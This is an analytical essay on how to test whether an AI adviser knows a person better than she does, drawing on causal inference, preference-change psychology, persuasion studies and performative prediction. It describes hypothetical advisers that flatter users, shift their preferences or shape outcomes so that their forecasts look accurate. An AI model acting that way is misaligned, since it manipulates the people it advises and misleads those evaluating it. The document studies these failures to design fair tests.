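# Testing whether an AI adviser knows a person better than they do, when its advice shapes what they later endorse

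## The claim under test and what a later endorsement can show

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. An AI adviser that recommends one option over another may also claim or imply that it knows what is good for a person better than she does. Its makers can point to people who took the advice and later said the choice had been right for them. Testing the claim means working out how strongly those answers support it. The tools for doing so come partly from statistics and partly from an old argument about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good.

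Suppose a woman can stay in her present job (option A) or accept an offer from another firm (option B). She describes her situation to an AI adviser, which recommends B and forecasts an 80% chance that she will endorse the move six months later. Endorsing an option here means judging afterwards that it was right for her. She accepts the offer, and when asked six months later, she says it was the right move.

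How far a person's later endorsement counts as a success for the adviser depends on what the adviser was supposed to know.

### What the adviser claims to know

The superior-knowledge claim is that an AI knows a person's interests or future verdicts better than she does. Interests and verdicts can differ, since she might be content in a job that is ruining her health. A tester can ask for a verdict but can only infer an interest, so the more testable version is that, before she decides, the adviser can forecast her verdicts on A and on B more accurately than she can. The claim is comparative, so a good forecast doesn't support it if she could have made the same forecast herself. The forecasts must also concern the verdicts she would reach without the adviser's influence, because bringing about the approval it forecasts would show the adviser's power over her rather than its knowledge of her.

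Claims like this are much older than AI. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, notes that a state which interferes with a citizen for her own good assumes it knows better than she does what is best for her. He concedes in a footnote that this assumption will often be false, because legislators work from generalisations about classes of people. An AI adviser that can draw on a year of someone's messages might seem to avoid that objection, which is part of the claim's appeal.

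Later endorsement looks like a natural test because she judges the advice by her own standard. Nobody has to settle what a good career is, and by the time she answers, she has lived with the option for half a year. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's similar description of parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise.

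A related standard now appears in the training of commercial AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts reliance as acceptable when a person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The standard applies to reliance rather than the accuracy of advice, and it depends on what the person would endorse if they reflected, which a survey answer may not reveal. The document also warns against sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support, and says that people's trust in AI should respond to whether that trust is warranted.

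The objection to relying on later endorsement is also old. Fernández Núñez opens with a passage in which John Rawls says paternalism cannot justify assaults on a person's convictions just because they "offer the prospect of securing consent later on". Chwang lists the worry about mind control among the four most serious objections to subsequent consent, which is consent given after the event. He generally replies that such objections count equally against consent given beforehand, or against neither. But Chwang is asking whether later consent can make an intervention permissible. Even if it can, the woman's yes might excuse the adviser for pushing her without showing that the adviser knew anything about her.

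### Four explanations of one yes

The adviser may have known her better than she knew herself. Perhaps she overestimated how much she would miss her colleagues, B suited her better than she expected, and the adviser had inferred this from what she wrote.

Or she would have chosen B anyway and been just as pleased with it. The recommendation was then correct and made no difference.

The advice may instead have changed what she wanted or how she judged. She may have begun to care more about advancement after reading that she had outgrown her job, and B did well by that measure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to keep her off unhealthy food and ends up endorsing its influence towards guilt-free unhealthy eating, an outcome her earlier self might have found horrifying. Advice-induced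 endorsement is endorsement that would not exist if no one had given the advice.

The last possibility is that the adviser flattered her. It called her brave and perceptive, she liked that, and when she answers the survey question about the move, she rates the adviser rather than the move.

More than one of these can be true at once. The adviser might have read her correctly and also flattered her, or it might have known what she wanted when she knew it too.

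The following notation distinguishes them. Let R be the recommendation she receives (none, A or B), and let D be the option she takes (A or B). Let V(r,d) be the verdict she would give after six months if she had received recommendation r and taken option d, with 1 for an endorsement and 0 for anything less. There are six such verdicts. For example, V(none,B) is her verdict on the new job had she taken it without a recommendation, and V(B,A) is her verdict on staying put after the adviser had recommended the new job. A recommendation can also change what she does, so D(none) denotes the option she would take without one. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) also treats decisions as varying with the recommendation.

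| Explanation of her yes | Comparison it concerns | Values it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser knew her | V(none,B) with V(none,A) | 1 and 0 |
| She would have chosen and endorsed B anyway | V(B,B) with V(none,D(none)) | D(none) is B, and both verdicts are 1 |
| The advice changed what she wanted or how she judged | V(B,B) with V(none,B) | 1 and 0 |
| She was flattered and is rating the adviser | Her recorded answer with V(B,B) | The answer is yes, whatever V(B,B) is |

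The knowledge explanation depends on a verdict about the job she left. If V(none,A) is also 1, she would have been content either way, and picking B for her took no insight. This may be quite common, because people come to accept what they have done. Chwang discusses the complaint that rose-tinted spectacles make subsequent consent too easy to get, and that bias would raise every V in the table. A 1 for B and a 0 for A in the top row would not be enough by themselves either, because an adviser that guessed at random between A and B would pick the better option half the time.

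A gap between V(B,B) and V(none,B) shows that the advice influenced her, but not whether that influence was bad. The adviser may have told her something true and useful about the new firm that she would never have learned otherwise. Carroll and colleagues find that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that looks sinister or welcome, depending on the story told about it. Advice can also change her view of the option she turns down. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker for whom a mistake hurts more when it goes against the recommendation. If that is true of her, V(B,A) could fall below V(none,A).

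### Why one person cannot settle it

She supplies only one of the six values, V(B,B), and only if she answers the question as asked. The other five belong to lives she did not lead. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit.

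Holland describes two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. Someone who wants to know what a light switch does can flick it on and off, as long as the timing makes no difference and the first flick doesn't affect the result of the second. Advice about a job meets neither condition. She cannot unhear the recommendation, her old post may have gone to someone else, and six months in a new firm will have changed her, whatever she thinks of it.

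The other way is to give up on the individual effect and estimate an average over many people. The tester compares the average verdict of those who receive the advice with that of those who do not. If people choose their own group, those who consult an AI may be more restless, richer, or more easily pleased, so the verdicts could differ even if the advice had no effect. Randomisation means letting chance decide who gets which recommendation, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck, which mostly evens out in large groups. A difference in verdicts that is too big to be luck then comes from the recommendation. The group that by chance receives no recommendation is the no-advice arm.

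*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this type in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings, and saw neither in the rest. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them. The rate of misclassified cases did not change, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

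Their analysis assumes that a recommendation can affect the outcome, such as whether an arrested person turns up for trial, only through the judge's decision. In the notation above, this means that V(B,B) equals V(none,B). The assumption is reasonable in a courtroom, because the arrested person does not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. It fails in the job case, because the woman who heard the advice also made the decision and later gave the verdict. Assuming it there would rule out the possibility that the advice changed her judgement, which is a large part of what a tester needs to investigate.

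Randomising the recommendation also does not randomise which option people take. Suppose that out of every hundred people, 40 would take B with or without advice, and 90% of them would endorse it. Another 30 would take B only if advised to, and 60% of them would endorse it. Suppose too that the advice changes nobody's verdict on B. Among the people who take B, 90% endorse it in the no-advice arm, compared with 77% (54 out of 70) in the advised arm. Comparing only these people would wrongly suggest that the advice lowered their opinion of B, when it actually led more people to take B who were less likely to endorse it. Comparing everyone in the two arms avoids this error, but it tests whether the advice left people happier with whatever they ended up doing, rather than whether it changed their opinion of B.

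In the closest large-scale experiment to the job case, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), people who were stuck on a decision used a website that chose for them by a randomised coin toss. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on whether to quit a job. People who reported making a change were substantially happier later than people who did not, but, as Levitt points out, the two groups differ in many ways besides the change. He therefore compared people by the result of their toss. On important decisions, about 56% had followed the toss after two months, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The journal version, also titled *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), reports that people whose toss came up for change were more satisfied with their decisions and happier six months later than those whose toss came up for staying as they were.

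The coin's instructions were random and used no information about the participants. If an AI adviser had given the same instructions to change, it could have cited many satisfied users as proof of its insight. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes, in which case change was decent advice for his participants in general. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the participants were volunteers, many never completed the follow-up surveys, and all the outcomes are self-reported.

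### Endorsement and approval

Approval is a person's rating of the adviser or its answer, such as a thumbs-up, a quality score, a wish to come back, or a reply to "How helpful was the advice?" Endorsement is her judgment of the option itself, such as her reply to "Was moving to the new firm right for you?" She could love the job and still resent the adviser for pushing her into it. Chwang gives an example of being glad of a result without accepting what someone did to bring it about. A prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad the bag is gone and still want him to pay for the bag.

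The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how little a favourable rating may mean. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK and had most of them discuss a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not followed it. The difference was the same in the hobby group between people who reported following a suggestion and those who did not. By then, well-being was no higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group.

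Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good. Or perhaps, as the researchers propose, people who report following advice may also be more likely to report feeling better, possibly because they think that is the expected answer. Either way, the extra point is almost no evidence of whether GPT-4o understood anyone's problem.

### The person's own forecast

The woman's yes tells us little about whether the adviser's 80% forecast was calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of its 80% forecasts come true. Checking this takes many forecasts. If she had said no, the adviser could fairly have replied that it had allowed a 20% chance of that.

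Even a well-calibrated adviser has not shown that it knows more than she does, because nobody asked for her own forecast. If she had put her chance of endorsing B at 85% before consulting the adviser, its forecast of 80% would have told her nothing new. If she had said 30%, the adviser would have done better in this instance, but a tester would want to see it do better across many people before calling the advantage knowledge. The test also needs both forecasts for option A, since the claim concerns how she would judge either path.

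She has to record her forecasts before she hears the recommendation, or the adviser's confidence may influence them. The adviser must not see her forecasts, because it could copy them. The tester should also seal the adviser's forecast. A sealed forecast is recorded before the outcome and never shown to the person it concerns. The 80% in the running case was not sealed, because she read it before she decided. She knows her own forecast, so the tester can only stop her from revising it.

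A tester also needs to set the follow-up date in advance. Levitt asked participants before the coin toss how likely they were to make the change. After two months they had changed less often than they predicted, but by six months the gap had gone. Those predictions were about what people would do rather than how they would judge it, but a tester who stopped at two months would have rated people's self-knowledge lower than one who waited for the six-month survey.

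## How advice can cause the endorsement it predicts

Psychologists found several ways of producing endorsement long before AI advisers existed. Some effects occur whenever a person makes a choice, with or without advice. Others begin when a person hears a forecast, before she acts on it. A tester can measure what hearing the advice added by comparing advised people with a no-advice group, but both groups make choices, so the effects of choosing remain in both.

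### Choosing an option and then liking it more

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, a pattern psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. They usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have done. People can ease that discomfort by playing down the faults of what they chose and the good points of what they rejected. If the same thing happens with jobs, the woman who moved to the new firm will think better of it, and worse of her old post, simply because she moved.

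Researchers repeated Brehm's design for half a century before Chen and Risen (2010) showed, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, that it produces spreading even when nobody's preferences change. Their objection requires only that people's ratings measure their preferences imperfectly and that their choices partly follow those preferences.

Suppose someone rates two posters at 7 out of 10. Ratings are noisy, so she probably doesn't like them equally. Say her true liking is 7.5 for one and 6.5 for the other, and she picks the one she truly prefers 80% of the time. When she rates them again, with fresh noise, she will on average rate the chosen poster higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points. Because her first ratings were equal, the experimenter records 0.6 points of spreading, even though her liking for each poster did not change.

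More generally, let u(A) and u(B) be her true liking for two items, and suppose her ratings are right on average. If she first rates the items equally and then chooses B, the expected spread is the average of u(B) − u(A) among people who did the same. That average is above zero whenever the choice reveals something about liking that the first ratings missed.

Chen and Risen tested this on 80 students in Chicago, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, as in Brehm's design. The other half made that choice after both rankings. Among those who chose between rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. Among those who had not yet chosen, the prints they would later choose and reject moved apart by 1.75 places, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Brehm's usual comparison,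 which drops people who choose the item they had ranked lower, would have found a statistically significant effect in the same data.

The psychologists Sagarin and Skowronski replied to this objection by arguing that the problem shrinks as choices become more random, according to *When Flexibility Is Stable*. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same in computer simulations. They also pooled four studies that had controlled for the problem and found that choosing changed preferences by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier pooling of studies that mostly had not. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that controlled for the problem, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign that researchers had been hiding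 null results.

Choosing does seem to change liking, by about two-thirds as much as psychologists once thought. An effect of that size could still matter to an adviser's record. If 70% of people would otherwise endorse a new job, and liking follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations would take the figure to about 82%. The real rise is probably smaller, because the 0.4 also includes the fall in liking for the rejected option. It is also unclear whether the effect lasts six months. One study followed people for three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that it reported no significant difference from the control condition at the end. They also doubt that the control was fair over so long a gap.

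People may also need to believe that a choice was theirs before they come to endorse it. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. They were actually shown nonsense, so their choices could not reflect their tastes. They still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked, and *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that this did not happen when they believed a computer had chosen. The result is fragile because it reached significance only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass, and *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reported no change among 44 participants who chose blindly between landscape pictures. If the finding holds, an adviser that recommends will produce more of this endorsement than one that decides for people.

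People develop this kind of liking for whichever option they took, so a tester should find it among people who followed a coin as well as among those who followed a well-informed adviser. It develops only if the person acts, or at least commits herself. Because it raises both V(none,B) and V(B,B), it creates no difference between an advised and an unadvised person who both take B, so comparing them would not detect it.

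The statistical objection applies to advisers too. Suppose an adviser's makers ask people to rate how much they like each job before the advice and again six months later, and report that people now like the job they chose more. The people who took B include many who had always liked it more than their first rating showed. Part of the rise would therefore have appeared even if they had rated both jobs twice with no advice or choice in between.

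### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden published an experiment in which they showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed over the chosen picture so that the person could explain the choice. On some trials they used a card trick to secretly hand over the other picture. According to *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook from UCF Pressbooks, the 120 students who took part immediately spotted only 13% of the swaps. After most swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

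Misleading people about what they chose can also alter what they choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between two faces in each of fifteen pairs, swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one in three pairs, and then repeated all the pairs without swaps. People picked the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap, even counting the swaps they had noticed. The experimenters decided which choices to reverse, so the gap cannot come from sorting people by what they already preferred, which was the flaw in Brehm's design.

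Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried the method on opinions about schools, health care and the environment instead of faces. Their 140 participants marked how far they agreed with twelve statements on a tablet, which then moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. The participants went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. They could correct anything that looked wrong, but left about half of the altered answers uncorrected.

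A few minutes later, attitudes on the altered questions had moved about 13 points out of 100 towards the false answer, relative to the untouched questions. After a week the difference was just under 5 points. The researchers also report that, after a week, 41% of the answers people had failed to correct were still on the wrong side of the midline, compared with 12% of untouched answers. That comparison may overstate the effect, because people were less confident about the answers they failed to correct, and uncertain answers are more likely to drift anyway. The 5-point figure avoids this problem because it includes every altered answer.

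Half of the participants also had to explain the answers on the screen. Among false answers that people accepted, giving reasons shifted attitudes a further 10 points or so at the first follow-up. This comparison, too, depends on who accepted the false answers. Across all altered answers in that experiment, the extra shift was about 3 points, which could be chance. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the study with 232 people and report the same pattern, including the stronger effect of giving reasons. The effect may not last as long with faces. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) reportedly found a change of preference at first but none a week later.

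Other evidence suggests that arguing for a position can change people's attitudes whether or not they felt free to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays, some of which argued against the writer's own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change more in people who feel they chose to write such an essay. The laboratories found no significant difference between people given high and low choice, though attitudes did differ between people who had written against their own view and those who had written on a neutral topic. This counts against the standard explanation of the effect, and suggests that a tester should be wary of an adviser that recommends an option and then invites the person to say why it suits her.

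The most serious criticism of choice blindness is that many people may notice the swaps without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning of the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and their pupils had widened on those trials too. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway. The evidence was weaker with faces, which the original studies used. Participants could identify only 29% of the face swaps they had not mentioned.

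Silent noticing would explain why people defend a picture they did not choose, but it is a less obvious explanation for why they choose it in a later round. For a test of advice, polite agreement is nearly as troublesome as real blindness, since either can lead people to say yes. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. People may therefore correct a confident-sounding adviser less often than they should.

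An AI adviser can put someone in this position without a card trick. It might summarise months of conversation and tell the woman that she has always put advancement ahead of security. If she never said so but doesn't correct it, she may start to reason from it. She doesn't have to change jobs, only to accept the summary and perhaps argue from it. A tester who has kept her original statement of what she wanted can check whether her later reasons resemble that statement or the adviser's version of it.

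### The pull of a displayed rating

Online shops and streaming services often show customers a predicted rating before they have tried a product. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments in which they altered such predictions. Participants watched television programmes or read jokes, saw what they took to be the system's prediction of their rating, and then gave their own. Their ratings moved towards the displayed number. With the jokes, where the researchers tested a wider range of distortions, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the distortion.

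Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The effect doesn't depend on making a choice, because the participants had not picked the programme or the joke. It makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. A system that shows a prediction of 4.5 stars before collecting ratings will get ratings closer to 4.5 than it would have without showing the prediction.

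The experiments don't establish whether people enjoyed the joke more or only used the scale differently. Similarly, if the woman with the 80% forecast remembers the figure and rates her new job eight out of ten, her opinion of the job may be the same as if she had never seen the forecast. A tester could randomly vary the number people see while holding the recommendation fixed, then check whether their answers change with the number. The tester could also ask a question that doesn't resemble the forecast, such as, in her case, how much extra pay she would need to return to her old firm. If the number affects only the ratings, it probably changed how people used the scale and not how they felt.

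### Being told that a match is good

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In 2014 Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, described an experiment on this effect in a blog post, *We Experiment on Human Beings!* The site calculated a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions. In the experiment, it showed some pairs a false percentage, and Rudder reported how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

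| Real match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Telling badly matched people that they were well matched raised the rate by 7 percentage points, while being well matched but told otherwise raised it by 6. By this measure, the label had about as large an effect as the compatibility it was supposed to report. Anyone who looked only at the pairs labelled 90% would have seen them do well and might have credited the matching formula, even though the label alone accounts for much of the difference.

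The experiment drew heavy criticism because the company had given users false information without asking them. It also has a statistical weakness, because the displayed percentage affected who sent a first message. Pairs who got that far under a true label may therefore have differed from those who did so under a false one. Rudder measured whether pairs went on to exchange four messages, which is weak evidence of whether they would later have judged the match a good one.

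In the job case, a woman who has read a forecast that she will probably thrive at the new firm may work harder in the first months, introduce herself to more people, and put a bad week down to settling in. She might then do well and sincerely endorse the move for good reasons, but the forecast would have caused her success. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction.

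For the forecast to affect the outcome this way, she has to hear it, take the job and then act differently in it. The effect might be weaker than on the dating site, where both people saw the percentage, because her new colleagues will not have seen her forecast. A tester can detect the effect by showing different forecasts to people whose real forecast is the same, as in the OkCupid table, and checking whether outcomes rise with the displayed figure. Records of what she did, such as hours worked or contacts made, would show whether extra effort came before the better outcome.

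### Forecasting one's own behaviour

People can also bring about their own predictions. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman had a caller ask residents of an American town whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if someone asked them. About 48% predicted they would. When a second caller later made the request, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with only 4% of people who had not been asked to predict.

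People predicted that they would behave far better than they would have if left alone. Making the predictions then changed their behavior enough to close more than half of the gap. Someone who looked only at the people who had made predictions would have thought they knew themselves rather better than they did.

Later studies found much smaller effects. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They also found little support for the leading explanations, including dissonance. The earlier effect may have been unusually large because the request was for charity, and few people like to predict that they will refuse such a request.

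Answering a question can be enough to have this effect, even without an adviser. This is a problem for any test that compares people's own forecasts with the adviser's. Asking the woman how likely she is to take job B, and to be glad of it, could make her more likely to take it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of how preferences form, argues more broadly that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so measuring the preference also influences it.

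Asking people to predict their own behaviour may change it, so a tester can ask everyone the same questions in the same order, leaving the advice as the only difference between the arms. Levitt's participants all predicted their own behaviour before the coin toss, so the comparison between heads and tails was fair even if the question had influenced them. But the tester can't learn from this how people would have behaved if nobody had asked. To measure the question's effect, the tester needs to compare people who make a forecast with otherwise similar people who don't.

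### How far language models move people

None of these experiments used a language model, and most used a single number or a brief encounter. A chatbot can argue with someone for half an hour and answer their objections. The largest studies of chatbot persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade almost 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. When the researchers combined the techniques that worked best, they estimated an average shift of about 16 percentage points towards the model's position. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of those conversations' original effect remained.

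Voters seem harder to persuade, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. A model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The corresponding shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

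These effects require only a conversation, without any action from the user. They also don't prove that a model understands the person it is talking to. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual made models only slightly more persuasive, while training and prompting them to persuade had a much larger effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model might thus win someone over to job B with arguments that would have worked on almost anybody.

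It is unclear how far the political figures apply to personal advice. The woman knows much more about her own job than most voters know about a policy, and she will soon find out what the new job is like, which could make the effect of the persuasion fade. But people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and Kanwal and Tran conclude from earlier research that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues did not measure whether talking to GPT-4o had changed what people wanted.

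A tester could look for endorsement that fades, which is one sign of persuasion. If the adviser argues for randomly chosen options, and people's opinions lean towards whichever one it argued for, the arguments caused the lean. Repeating the question at one month and at six would show how much of the lean remains once people have experienced the job. Fading alone wouldn't be conclusive, because enthusiasm for a new job often fades without advice, so the tester has to compare the rate of fading with that in the no-advice arm.

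An adviser could come to rely on these routes without anyone intending it to. Carroll and colleagues show why with a hypothetical user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system pushes them on him, he scores the experience at −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and he scores each later push at +100. A system trained to maximise the sum of his scores will convert him as long as it looks more than two steps ahead, because the later scores outweigh the first. The example is mathematical and its numbers are made up, but a company that trained a career adviser on endorsement after six months would create a similar incentive, since the adviser could raise its score by finding people better jobs or by changing what they wanted from a job.

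## Why a record of accurate forecasts is not enough

People's reactions to a forecast might make it wrong, so economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a forecaster could still build up an accurate record. The mathematics that grew out of this argument shows how an adviser can be repeatedly right about people it knows nothing about.

### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible. Walter Friedman's history *Fortune Tellers* (2014) quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do. He thought adding more people made the problem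 worse.

People's responses to a forecast can make it false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on forecasts that change outcomes, gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and clog it. Responses can also make a forecast come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both effects in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps him at home. If a model predicts that he will probably die, they may withdraw treatment, and he dies.

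Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which can't affect anything because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one. Let R(p) be what happens when the forecaster announces p. A public forecast p is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

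Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a pencil and a square to explain why there must be a forecast that comes true when announced. The bottom of the square shows the announced probability, from 0% to 100%, and the side shows the resulting frequency on the same scale. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A line R, drawn from the left edge to the right edge, shows how the frequency responds to the announcement. R must start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it, because a frequency can't be below 0% or above 100%. If R is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

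The proof requires a response without jumps, and it doesn't locate the crossing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to calculate the crossing, a forecaster would have to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the announcement. Some economies have no crossing. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may be impossible unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that a correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts tend to defeat themselves.

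Grunberg and Modigliani took their result to mean that the hard part of social forecasting was private forecasting. Anyone who could work out what would happen if a forecast were kept private could, in principle, also allow for the effect of making it public. Palacio-Vera finds an exception when people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and fully believe the forecaster. A correct public forecast can then exist even though a correct private one does not. A forecaster in that position could be right every time it made a public forecast without knowing what would have happened if it had not made one.

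### Making 75% true

Suppose an adviser recommends a change of job to thousands of people and tells them all the same probability p that they will endorse the move. Suppose also that the share who go on to endorse it is

R(p) = 0.30 + 0.60p.

Each extra ten points on the forecast then adds six points to endorsement. A forecast p is self-consistent if it equals the endorsement rate it produces, so p = 0.30 + 0.60p, which gives p = 0.75. If the adviser tells everyone there is a 75% chance they will endorse the move, 75% of them will. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though it has read nothing these people wrote.

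The adviser doesn't need the formula either. If it announces a forecast of 50% to one group of people, 60% will endorse. If it announces 60% to the next group, 66% will endorse, and if it then announces 66%, 69.6% will. Each round removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%, so after ten rounds the forecast is within a fifth of a point of 75%. Companies do much the same whenever they update a model on their latest data.

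The slope of 0.60 makes the arithmetic easy but is probably too steep. The OkCupid results correspond to a slope of about 0.1. Nobody has measured the slope for career advice from a chatbot.

People also differ. If half are restless, with a response of 0.36 + 0.60p, and half are settled, with a response of 0.24 + 0.60p, the average is the same as before. Telling everyone 75% therefore still looks perfectly accurate overall, although 81% of the restless people and 69% of the settled ones endorse the move. A tester would find the error by checking the two groups separately.

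An adviser that could tell the groups apart would forecast 90% to the restless and 60% to the settled, and both forecasts would be right. The adviser would have learned a real difference between the groups, but its record would make that difference look larger than it is. When both groups hear the same forecast, their endorsement rates differ by 12 points. When they hear 90% and 60%, the rates differ by 30 points, and the difference in forecasts produces the other 18.

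### More than one forecast can be right

A straight-line response that climbs less steeply than the diagonal crosses it only once, but a curve can cross it several times. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response is

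R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product of the three brackets is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

This curve forms a shallow S around the diagonal of the square. It is above the diagonal up to 10%, below it from 10% to 60%, above it from 60% to 90%, and below it after 90%.

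An adviser's forecast might affect whether people later endorse taking a new job, if a gloomy forecast makes them half-hearted about the move and a cheerful one makes them commit to it. Two advisers could then serve identical groups of people, one forecasting a 10% chance of endorsement and the other 90%. Both would have perfect records, even though their users would draw opposite conclusions about whether the job suited them.

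An adviser that keeps updating its forecast on its latest results will end up near either 90% or 10%, depending on where it starts. From 65% it moves to 66% and climbs slowly towards 90%, while from 55% it moves to 54% and sinks towards 10%. It would stay at 60% only if it started exactly there, because the curve is steeper than the diagonal at that point and any small error grows. The first forecast may therefore determine whether most people end up glad they moved. The question "What is her chance of endorsing this job?" may have several correct answers, and a tester may have to report a set of them.

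### Scoring an adviser that changes the outcome

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put these ideas into the language of machine learning. They write θ for the settings of a forecasting model that training adjusts to fit the data. The distribution map, D, describes how people respond to the model. D(θ) is the mix of characteristics and outcomes once the model with settings θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, because using the model doesn't change the data.

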